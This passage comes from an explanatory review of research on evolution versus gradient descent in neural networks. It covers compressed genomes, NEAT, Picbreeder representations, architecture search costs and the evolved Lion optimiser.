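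For recognising handwritten digits, the genome network had about 2,000 weights and generated a large network with about 600,000, a 322-fold compression. The generated network scored 94% before any further training, close to the 98% of a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression it still scored 79%, where guessing gives 10%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the ability depends on how the weights are arranged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. On the video game BeamRider, performance before further training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. That is only about a fifth of the 17,000-fold compression that a human brain would need by the lowest estimate.

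Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to keep general features and discard specific ones, but the transfer results were mixed:

- **Digits to clothing.** A network generated for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that both tasks are too simple to require general features of images.
- **Photographs to house numbers.** A network generated for CIFAR-10 learned to read house numbers as fast as one that started with all the original weights, though it inherited 92 times fewer numbers. Its first layer transferred better than a direct copy did, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 rounds of training instead of 4.8. Its last two layers made learning slower than random ones, much as late layers did in the experiments of Yosinski and colleagues.
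- **Running under stronger gravity.** A simulated cheetah trained without compression often found odd ways to move, such as sliding on its chin. These failed when gravity rose by 50%. A cheetah from a network with 4.9-fold compression ran normally and adapted to the new gravity much faster.

The compressed networks started with higher scores on their original task, but from there they improved at the same rate as a network trained from scratch that had reached the same score. In these tests, the bottleneck passed on ability rather than a better way of learning, which fits Zador's account better than Patel's.

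The experiment tests the bottleneck, not natural selection. Gradient descent trained both networks, and each new genome drew on weights that the previous generation had learned, which genes cannot do, so the process is closer to compressed pre-training. The experiment is good evidence that a pre-trained network can contain far less essential structure than its size suggests, but it provides little evidence about whether blind mutation would find the same rules.

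### Inheriting only the starting weights

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026) tried to remove the inheritance of learned weights in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint that the journal *eLife* published with its reviews. Each network in a population starts with its own weights, trains briefly by gradient descent, and is tested. The test scores determine which networks become parents. Their children inherit the weights that the parents had before training, plus random noise, so selection favours starting weights that help networks learn well. Midler and Pan Vazquez call this method "evolutionary conditioning".

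The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. After 2,000 generations, the conditioned networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent or a genetic algorithm reached all 1,000. Yet in the same situations, the conditioned networks pushed in the same direction as the successful ones more often than chance would predict.

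The second task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Here too, scores did not improve over 4,000 generations, but the starting weights did. A network with ordinary random weights needed an average of 1,597 rounds of gradient descent to learn the task almost perfectly, while a conditioned one needed 148, about an eleventh as many. Shuvaev and colleagues did not find this kind of gain in learning speed.

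The reviewers liked the question but were not convinced by the evidence. One called the computational set-up incomplete and asked for a baseline without selection, in which networks train briefly and receive noise, over and over. A rough calculation shows why the missing baseline matters. The starting weights for the second task lay between −0.1 and 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and over 4,000 generations noise alone would spread the weights to

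$$0.01 \times \sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

or about eleven times the original spread. Since the size of the starting weights alone can speed up training, as it did for Raghu and colleagues, drift may explain part of the gain, and selection might have contributed little.

The same reviewer objected that the networks evolved on one task and then learned that same task, whereas natural evolution prepares animals for many. Evolving networks on a range of tasks and testing them on a new one would show whether the inherited structure is reusable. With a single task, the method is also inefficient. If the population stayed at 100 networks, each trained for 100 rounds, the 4,000 generations used 40 million rounds to save later networks about 1,450 rounds each. About 28,000 later networks would have to be trained before the savings matched the rounds used, and anyone who has one trained network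 can copy it instead.

The second reviewer noted that inheriting untrained starting points goes back to Hinton and Nowlan's question marks, and that the algorithm closely resembles ES-MAML (2020). The reviewer also asked how the result changes with the amount of training per generation, since a network that fails after 100 rounds but succeeds after 148 may depend heavily on that choice. Letting only three networks become parents could also matter.

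MAML uses gradient descent in its outer loop to find starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning work well. ES-MAML uses evolution strategies for the same purpose. Selection and gradient descent can therefore be compared fairly on small networks by giving both outer loops the same varied tasks and the same amount of computation, then measuring how quickly the resulting networks learn an unseen task. Midler and Pan Vazquez compared their method with gradient descent only in the inner loop, so their study does not show which outer loop is the better source of reusable structure.

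## Evolved and gradient-trained networks on the same tasks

In the simulations so far, researchers mostly compared one kind of evolution with another. Testing whether evolution produces reusable structure that gradient descent misses requires giving both the same task. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues did this with logic circuits and simulated robots in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025). They measured how far each method got through a series of increasingly difficult tasks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues took pairs of networks that draw the same picture and compared what happens inside them. Both studies use the neuroevolution algorithm NEAT.

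### How NEAT grows a network

NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) starts with a population of very small networks and lets them grow over the generations. A network's genome is a list of its units and a list of the connections between them. Mutations change the strength of a connection, add a connection between two existing units, or put a new unit in the middle of a connection. Because the search tries small networks first, it has an inductive bias towards simple solutions.

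XOR is a small example of why a network has to grow. The smallest network connects the two inputs $x$ and $y$ directly to the output, and no choice of strengths makes it compute XOR. Suppose mutations add a unit $h$ that receives both inputs and turns on only when both are on. The sum

$$x + y - 2h$$

is then 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 0 when both are on. Feeding this result and a third input into a copy of the same part gives the parity of three bits, that is, whether an odd number of them are on.

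Crossover is awkward when two parents have different wiring, because the same part may be in different places in their genomes. NEAT gives every new connection a number when it first appears, and descendants inherit the number. If one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other has 1, 2 and 4, NEAT can match 1 and 2 and treat the rest as later additions. The original algorithm also makes networks compete mainly with similar ones, so a new unit has some time to become useful before selection can remove it.

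HyperNEAT, a later variant, uses NEAT to evolve a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. The small network receives the positions of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Because the strength depends on position, the small network can produce symmetric or repeating patterns of connections. The researcher usually has to choose the positions by hand. Shuvaev and colleagues' "genome" network generates connection strengths in much the same way, but from binary labels instead of positions.

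### Learning in steps

Nisioti and colleagues divided their tasks into levels that a learner had to master in order, so that each level served as a source task for the next. The parity task starts with two bits, and each later level adds another. In a second task, the network imitates a much simplified arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that carries out operations such as adding one to a number. Control bits select the operation. Each of the nine levels adds an operation, and the network must still perform all the earlier ones.

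The third task is a maze in which a simple ball-shaped robot must pass seven waypoints in the right order. The robot cannot sense the waypoints, but its reward rises with the number it has passed and its progress towards the next.

The study ran ten independent trials of each method. Besides NEAT and HyperNEAT, it tested CMA-ES, which evolves the weights of a network with a fixed structure, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO uses gradients to make rewarded actions more likely and limits how much the network's behaviour can change in one update.

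| Method | What it adjusts | Parity | Logic unit | Waypoints passed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | Wiring and weights, by evolution | Solved every level | Stopped at level 5 | About 5 |
| CMA-ES | Weights, by evolution | Solved every level | Solved every level | About 3 |
| HyperNEAT | A small network that generates the weights | Failed after some early progress | Failed after some early progress | About 3 |
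| PPO | Weights, by gradient descent | Stalled at level 1 | Stalled at level 1 | 1 |

PPO solved six-bit parity perfectly when Nisioti and colleagues skipped the earlier levels and trained it directly on that task. Its failure after training on the levels was therefore caused by negative transfer, not by the difficulty of the final problem. NEAT did slightly worse without the levels.

When the level changes, a network that has learned to use two bits and ignores the third answers correctly whenever the third bit is off and incorrectly whenever it is on. Its score falls from 100% to 50%, and it has to reverse half of its answers while keeping the other half. PPO learns only from the actions it tries, and if it gives its old answers nearly all the probability, it may seldom try the opposite ones. Nisioti and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to the trouble reinforcement learning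 has when the task changes during training.

NEAT's result fits Valiant's suggestion that evolution can reach parity rules in stages. PPO's success on six bits is consistent with the theory that parity is hard for gradient descent, because that difficulty grows exponentially with the number of bits. Six bits give only 64 possible inputs and 64 parity rules, few enough for a learner to manage without any hint about which rules are close to the correct one.

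CMA-ES was the only method to solve every level of both circuit tasks, and it cannot change the wiring, so NEAT's ability to grow new parts can't fully explain the results. We also can't tell from the scores whether the evolved networks copied an XOR part or found some other solution at each level.

The methods did not run under quite equal conditions. Each evolved candidate was scored on every possible input, while PPO received randomly drawn inputs one at a time. Nisioti and colleagues tuned NEAT and HyperNEAT on six-bit parity, and tuned PPO separately for the circuits and the robots. They left CMA-ES at its default settings, which may have hurt its performance in the maze.

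### Variety, obstacles and a more complex body

In the maze, PPO got stuck at the first waypoint even when its input included the coordinates of the next one. MAP-Elites, another evolutionary method, divides the possible outcomes into cells, in this case small areas of the maze, and keeps the best candidate in each. Its robots explored the whole maze but received little reward, because reaching the end is highly rewarded only after passing the waypoints in order. In the same maze without waypoints, this variety let MAP-Elites find the exit. Sorting the candidates by waypoints passed might have helped, since variety is useful only if it preserves the intermediate steps that the task needs.

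NEAT also did best when a simulated cheetah had to run over obstacles of increasing height. PPO learned to run faster but often flipped the cheetah over. When every obstacle was at maximum height from the start, PPO got stuck at the first one, and NEAT got past mainly by tumbling.

NEAT lost its advantage in the maze when Nisioti and colleagues replaced the ball with a robot ant, whose legs the network has to coordinate. With the ant, NEAT reached only the first waypoint. In another maze, HyperNEAT escaped a dead end that trapped PPO, but only with the simple robot. A likely reason, based on Nesterov's theory, is that a more complex body makes more weights matter, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

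Nisioti and colleagues compared evolution with reinforcement learning from scratch, which Karpathy also considers a poor way to train an agent. None of the networks were pre-trained, so the study does not test whether pre-training can replace evolution. The only reinforcement learning algorithms they tested were PPO and a simple variant, although other algorithms are designed for changing tasks.

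### Every neuron as a picture

Kumar and colleagues used networks from the Picbreeder website. A visitor saw 15 pictures and selected one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced the next 15 by mutation and crossover. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue from it. There was no set target, so someone breeding pictures of an egg could notice that a mutant looked like a teapot and pursue that instead.

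A small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, draws each picture. For every pixel, it takes the horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the hue, saturation and brightness. Its units can apply functions such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a bell curve, which is symmetric around zero. HyperNEAT uses the same kind of network to draw a pattern of connections instead of a picture.

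This design makes the inside of the network unusually easy to inspect. A researcher can record one hidden unit's activity at every pixel and display the values as colours to show everything the unit does across the image. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

For their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues used an evolved network that draws a skull. They rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, because gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with NEAT's irregular wiring. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network to reproduce the skull, using all 65,536 pixels at each of 100,000 steps. The trained network had the same layers as the evolved one and produced practically the same output. They repeated the procedure with a butterfly and an apple. A revision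 of the paper in October 2026 corrected some wording and credited Büdenbender with an earlier description of the rearrangement, but did not change the experiments.

The hidden units of the two skull networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units represent the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the units show irregular patches of fine detail, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output, after 12 hidden layers.

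### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network keeps separate versions of the same concept in several disconnected places. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing hair colour in an image generator also changes the trees in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

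Two formulas for drawing a pair of eyes make the difference concrete. Let $g$ be a narrow symmetric bump, high near zero and zero everywhere else, and let

$$A(x) = g(|x| - c), \qquad B(x) = g(x - a) + g(x + b)$$

When $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal 3, both formulas draw one eye at 3 and the other at −3, so nobody could tell the formulas apart from the picture. Changing $c$ to 4 moves both eyes outwards, to 4 and −4, while changing $a$ to 4 moves one eye and leaves the other at −3. Formula $A$ contains the rule that the eyes match, but in $B$ they match only because two separate numbers happen to be equal. This makes $B$ fractured, and if $a$ also shifted the mouth, $B$ would be entangled.

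*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise states, in causal terms, that two networks can be equivalent under observation and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them.

Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing any weight produced a meaningless distortion, and nearly all the changes broke the symmetry. They printed the weight sweeps that showed each network at its best and published the complete set online.

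Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has well-organised features spread over several units, which no single unit or weight would reveal. They displayed the combinations of units that capture the most variation, and these looked only slightly more orderly than single units. When they changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, but the trained one did not. Networks with a more conventional type of unit were fractured too.

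These sweeps are relevant to reuse because mutation and fine-tuning both change weights. If small changes mostly produce other plausible skulls, a search for a new skull should be easier. But this evidence is indirect, since Kumar and colleagues did not run the direct test of transfer, which would be to train both networks on a new picture and compare how quickly they learn.

### What a single skull can show

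The experiment did little to push gradient descent toward reusable structure. The network was trained only to match the pixels of one image, and formula $B$ matches them as well as formula $A$. In the theory of transfer, a learner needs varied source tasks to identify the features they share, and a single skull is only one task. Pre-training on text is far more varied. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric.

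The sample is also small. The detailed comparison covers three of the thousands of pictures visitors bred, and all three look like something familiar. People like symmetry, so their choices may have favoured networks with a unit that computes it. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier study that found orderly representations were common in Picbreeder networks, so the three are probably not flukes. It is unclear whether the finding holds for tasks other than drawing.

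The skull experiment is still a useful small model of the argument that text records the results of thinking but not the process. The trained skull network stands for the language model and the evolved one for the brain. The trained network reproduced all its training outputs but almost none of the organisation behind them. A network can therefore copy outputs without recovering the structure that produced them, but the experiment does not show how often this happens when the outputs are as varied as human writing.

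### Whether gradient descent is to blame

Kumar and colleagues use "conventional SGD" (stochastic gradient descent) to mean training a fixed network towards one target. They do not attribute fracture to gradient descent itself, because they expect that evolution with a fixed target would often produce it too. They cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images. These networks had considerably more units and connections than the ones that originally produced the images. Larger size is only weak evidence of fracture, but it suggests that the target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients.

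Picbreeder also differed from ordinary training in that its networks grew and people judged the results, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. Kumar and colleagues favour an explanation based on the order in which a network acquires its features. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of its history, long before any of them looked like a skull, and next developed a face. Every later change built on that symmetry. The trained network was fitted directly to the skull image and learned its two sides separately.

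Kumar and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen in language models. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, but a model is trained on both from the start of pre-training. It may therefore develop one way of adding numbers for calculus and another for counting objects. Better ordering of the training text might help, but they doubt that anyone could work out a good order for billions of topics. The idea is still speculative for language models, but it agrees with simulations in which goals that varied but shared parts produced modules, since the history of the search mattered in those simulations too.

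### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder had no target, but its visitors guided the search with evolved vision and a lifetime of learning, so their taste may have supplied much of the structure. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to see whether machines could do the choosing.

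Earle and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro in their main experiments. In each session, the model started a new picture or continued one from the shared archive, chose parents for 20 generations, and published one result. They ran each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. They compared the archives with the record of human breeding, which contains 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry. In the table, the first score measures how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 everyday things, and the other two measure how varied its pictures are in appearance and in meaning.

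| Who chose the pictures | Everyday things | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model was nearly as good as people at breeding recognisable things, but its archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choice. It tended to publish dozens of slight variations on the same picture. Earle and colleagues then generated short descriptions of different personalities and gave one to the model at the start of each session. This raised the variety of the pictures to nearly the human level, and the variety of their meanings slightly above it. Part of the increase came from dense, unreadable patterns, which made up 10–20% of these archives, so the scores overstate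 the improvement.

The human and model lineages also took different routes. One human lineage passed through a face, an eye and a frog before reaching a car, while one model lineage went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. People seem to make larger jumps between ideas.

The scores describe the pictures and their family tree but don't measure the networks that draw them. Sweeping the weights of the model-bred networks would be a useful next step. If the networks were unified, a search without a fixed target would seem to be enough to produce that structure, at least with a model that has learned from human images. If they were fractured, human taste would seem more important than Kumar and colleagues' account suggests.

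### Regular features from gradient descent

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, November 2026) reports a way to get more regular representations without evolution. Two of the paper's four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent check.

Their method adds a second, small network, which they call a unified factored organiser. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. While the main network learns its task, the autoencoder receives the activity of its hidden units. Gradient descent trains the main network to reduce

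$$\text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{rebuilding error}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. A picture with a simple pattern is easier to rebuild, so the main network benefits from making its units regular. For the butterfly, one version compresses a unit's activity over all 65,536 pixels into just two numbers.

The main network could avoid the pressure by shrinking all its activity towards zero, so the program first rescales every unit's activity to the same average and spread. The autoencoder could also remove the pressure by learning to rebuild irregular patterns. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues update it only on the parts it already rebuilds best, which are a quarter of the pixels in the two-number version.

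With this addition, the butterfly network's units became more symmetric and followed the shape of the wings more closely than those of an ordinary trained network. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less well. Sheppard and colleagues judge these networks by how their units look. Regular pictures are encouraging, but a weight sweep would be needed to show that each weight controls something meaningful.

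They also measured an effect on learning, using division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems. A small transformer trained on half of them soon solves those but fails on the other half for tens of thousands of training steps. It then starts to solve the other half too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

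Sheppard and colleagues counted the training steps the transformer needed to solve 99% of the unseen problems. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the median over eight runs was 98,000 steps, and adding the autoencoder reduced it to 8,000. Without weight decay, the autoencoder reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with it did not generalise within the training limit.

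The 12-fold figure needs some qualification. It counts the transformer's steps but not the autoencoder's computation. Sheppard and colleagues tuned their method by trial and error, but chose a weight decay strength that gave reliable timing, not necessarily the fastest learning. The fastest version also needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which works for 9,312 problems but not for text.

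A version without that restriction took 13,000 steps. With the same version, an autoencoder with fixed random weights still reduced the median to 33,000. Part of the benefit therefore comes from forcing the transformer's activity into a few simple patterns, regardless of what the autoencoder has learned about regularity. The unseen problems belong to the same task as the training problems, so the experiment measures generalisation within a task rather than transfer to a new one.

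These results weaken the case that gradient descent unavoidably produces fracture. An engineer can change the training objective and still use gradient descent, which may take far less compute than an open-ended evolutionary search.

### Signs of fracture in large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, and the first evidence they give is inconsistent behaviour. In each of three trials, GPT-3 correctly added a few pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator that OpenAI released in 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's hand.

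Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is unified or fractured. The generator may fail only because it has seen many more human hands. Success would not prove that a model is unified either, because the trained skull network is fractured and still draws a perfect skull. If failures support the hypothesis but successes do not count against it, no test scores could refute it. Evidence has to come from inside the models, or from specific predictions about which skills will fail to transfer.

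Evidence from inside trained networks is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracks the board with many narrow rules, and that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found smooth, orderly structures for counting, colours and the days of the week in language models, but also a 2026 result in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that did not change their meaning.

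*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that size helps, although it was not designed to test the fracture hypothesis. Its problems require an unstated intermediate step. To get from a university to a telephone calling code, for example, a model has to identify the country. The experimenters copied the internal signal for this step from one type of problem into another and measured the effect on the answer. In Google's open model Gemma 2, the version with 27 billion weights had a recognisable mechanism for the step, and the signal transferred better between types of problem when the prompt held more examples. The version with 2 billion weights had only a weak and noisy form of it.

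Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may be close to unified on topics with plenty of training data and fractured on those with little. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect fracture to do the most harm at the edges of knowledge, where models would be clumsy with new material. The strong form of that prediction has become harder to defend because GPT-6 Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Researchers could still test a narrower version by teaching a model a better method for a skill in one well-covered subject, then checking whether it uses that method in a rarely covered one.

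## Evolutionary searches for architectures and algorithms: cost and reuse

Kumar and colleagues compared networks produced entirely by evolution with networks produced entirely by gradient descent. Engineers usually combine the two methods, using an evolutionary search to choose a network's design, called its architecture, and gradient descent to set the weights of each candidate. Later users take only the architecture and train it from scratch on their own data. The records of these projects show how much computation it actually took to evolve reusable structure, whereas Cotra could only estimate the computation for natural evolution.

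### Breeding a building block

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved the design of cells, the small modules that are stacked to form an image classifier. They kept the overall plan of the stack fixed. A cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies an operation from a short list to each, and adds the two outputs. A mutation either changes where one operation gets its input or swaps the operation for another.

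Their procedure, an "ageing tournament", runs as follows.

1. Make 100 random designs, train each briefly on CIFAR-10, and score it on images held back from training.
2. Draw 25 times at random from the 100 models, allowing repeats, and make the most accurate model drawn the parent.
3. Copy the parent's design, mutate it, and train the child from random weights.
4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest model, however good it is.
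5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has trained 20,000 models.

The usual tournament removes the worst model in the sample instead, so a model that scored well by luck can keep producing children until the search ends. With ageing, every model leaves the population after 100 rounds. The best model has a 22% chance of being in any given sample, so it becomes a parent about 22 times at most. After that, its design survives only in descendants, which have to train well from new random weights. Real and colleagues think this steers the search towards good designs rather than lucky models. Designs meant for reuse must also train well from new random weights, because later users start from them too.

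One evolutionary search used 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet. It reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best hand-made design in their comparison and 82.7% for a design of similar size found by reinforcement learning. The design therefore transferred to a task with 100 times as many classes as the one used in the search, though both tasks involve classifying photographs.

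They also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same code. Evolution improved fastest early on. Reinforcement learning caught up in accuracy but produced networks that needed more computation, and random search came last.

### A stronger random search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, objected that such comparisons handicap random search by giving bad candidates as much training as good ones. They tried two versions that needed less computation. In the first, every design trained for one pass through the data, the best quarter trained four times as long, and the selection repeated. In the second, all designs shared one large set of weights, and each batch of examples updated only the weights used by one randomly chosen design. They then used the finished weights to rank thousands of designs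 without training each one separately.

They compared the results on CIFAR-10 with those of published searches, including DARTS. DARTS puts all the possible operations into one network, each with an adjustable strength, and uses gradient descent to find the strongest.

| Search method | GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B, a sister design) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
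| Gradient descent (DARTS, rerun) | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

Evolution beat the better random search by 0.3 percentage points, or 30 of the 10,000 test photographs, but used about 325 times as much computation. The comparison is loose because the two searches that used the most computation chose from a different set of possible designs. Random search results also varied between runs. The version with shared weights averaged 2.92% error over six runs, and the table shows the best of them.

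If random choices come this close, much of the useful structure must already be in the set of designs being searched, put there by the people who chose the stack of cells and the list of operations. The evolutionary search adds only the last few tenths of a point, which may still be worthwhile if enough people reuse the result.

### The energy bill of the Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) describes a search for a better transformer, using English-to-German translation as the test. The search began with the ordinary Transformer in its first population instead of random designs. Candidates had to score well at hurdles early in training to be trained further. Over 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first hurdle, which cut the total from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million. The resulting network had 37% fewer weights than a large Transformer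 and needed 25% less energy to reach the same accuracy.

The search became famous for its carbon emissions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated them at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), whose authors included the three people who had run the search, put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, from 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity.

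The estimate was 88 times too high for two reasons. Strubell and colleagues assumed every candidate was a full-size Transformer, but the search used a smaller one and processed an eighth as much text per step, which accounts for a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from assuming ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, when the search ran on Google's own chips (TPUs) in one of its data centres. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details were hard to find in the original paper.

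The correction doesn't affect Strubell and colleagues' earlier estimate of the search's price, $44,000 to $147,000 at cloud rates. They based it on a separate calculation that the search would take 32,623 hours on one TPU, close to the 32,633 hours in the records.

The search used about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations in total, which is 1% of the computation for training GPT-3 and tens of billions of billions of times less than Cotra's figure for natural evolution. A directed search can therefore use far less computation than a large pre-training run. But this search started from a design that people had already invented and reduced the computation needed to train it by about a quarter. We can infer little from its operation count about how much computation it would take to evolve a transformer from simple parts.

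### Dividing the cost among later runs

Some readers of the first estimate charged the whole search to every training run. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, point out that training the finished network once emits only 2.4 kilograms. The search happens once, so the fair method is to divide its cost among the runs that benefit. If the search uses energy $C$, an ordinary run uses $E$, and the new design saves a share $s$ of that, the search has paid for itself after

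$$n = \frac{C}{s \times E}$$

runs. Here $C$ is 7.5 MWh and $s$ is 25% for translation. The table applies the same saving to some larger models, which is an assumption, since these models did not use the design.

| Training run | Energy per run | Saving at 25% | Runs needed to repay the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Transformer for translation | 0.04 MWh | 0.01 MWh | 750 |
| GShard-600B, a translation model | 24 MWh | 6 MWh | 2 |
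| T5, a language model | 86 MWh | 21 MWh | 1, nearly three times over |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | 322 MWh | 1, about 43 times over |

A search for a better small translation model would therefore be wasteful unless hundreds of people used the result, while for a model like GPT-3 even a 1% saving would be enough to offset the search. The one real case is Google's chatbot Meena, which used the Evolved Transformer and took 232 MWh to train. Patterson and colleagues estimated that the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 15 times what the search emitted. Assuming the 25% saving measured on translation, Meena would have saved about 77 MWh, ten times the energy of the search, so the savings outweighed the search by either estimate.

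Designing a model by hand also takes computation. Patterson and colleagues could not compare their search with human design work because almost nobody reports the total computation used to develop a model. Strubell and colleagues reported it for one of their own models, which analyses the grammar of sentences. Over six months they ran 4,789 training jobs, many of them to tune settings, which took 9,998 GPU-days in total. That is three times as many as one search by Real and colleagues, though the GPUs were different.

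### Whether the savings hold elsewhere

The calculation assumes that $s$ stays the same when other people use the design in their own code and on their own tasks. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* for more than 40 published changes to the Transformer, using one codebase and one training recipe, and found that most did not improve performance. They suggest that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tried them, or depend on details of one implementation.

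Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model with three random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points in the average score on 12 tests. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, but only two of these gains remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. A model with one of those two changes then failed to train at 3 billion weights.

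One of the 19 came from an evolutionary search. In 2021 So and other Google researchers used 6.2 MWh to evolve a design called Primer, which Patterson and colleagues say matches the original Transformer's quality 4.2 times faster. Part of Primer is a small change to the function each unit applies, which sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, this change scored 48.8% against 48.3% for the baseline, but the gain was not significant after the correction.

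This does not refute the claim for Primer as a whole, because Zhao and colleagues tested one part of it, compared accuracy rather than speed, and used a more modern baseline that already had a better function than the 2017 Transformer. But it shows how $s$ can shrink. An evolved part may save a lot relative to the design the search started from, and much less once people have improved that design by other means.

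In another of their results, replacing the function that sets how much attention each word gets left the model's error at predicting text only 2.4% above the baseline, but its average accuracy on the 12 tests fell by 16 points. A search that selected on prediction error alone to save compute could have kept this change.

### An evolved optimiser

Nearly every network needs an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, whereas an architecture suits only one family of networks. The compute used to find a better optimiser could therefore be spread over many more training runs. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved optimisers as short programs. They started from a version of Adam, the standard hand-designed optimiser, and mutated its code by adding, deleting or altering lines. They used each program to train small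 networks, then retested the best programs on larger tasks to weed out those that worked only on small ones. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly twice as many as the search for the Evolved Transformer.

After simplifying the winning program by hand, they called it Lion. It keeps a running average of past gradients, mixes in the current one, and uses only the sign of the result:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \times \text{sign}(u)$$

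Here $u$ is the mixture and $\alpha$ is the step size. The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly. If $u$ is 0.003 for one weight and −2 for another, the first weight goes down and the second goes up by the same amount. Lion stores one extra number per weight and Adam stores two, so Lion uses less memory.

Lion also worked well on larger tasks than those used in the search. Chen and colleagues report that it raised the ImageNet accuracy of image-classifying transformers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation needed for pre-training on a much larger image collection by up to a factor of five. On language models it performed about as well as Adam or slightly better. The gains were small when training used small batches.

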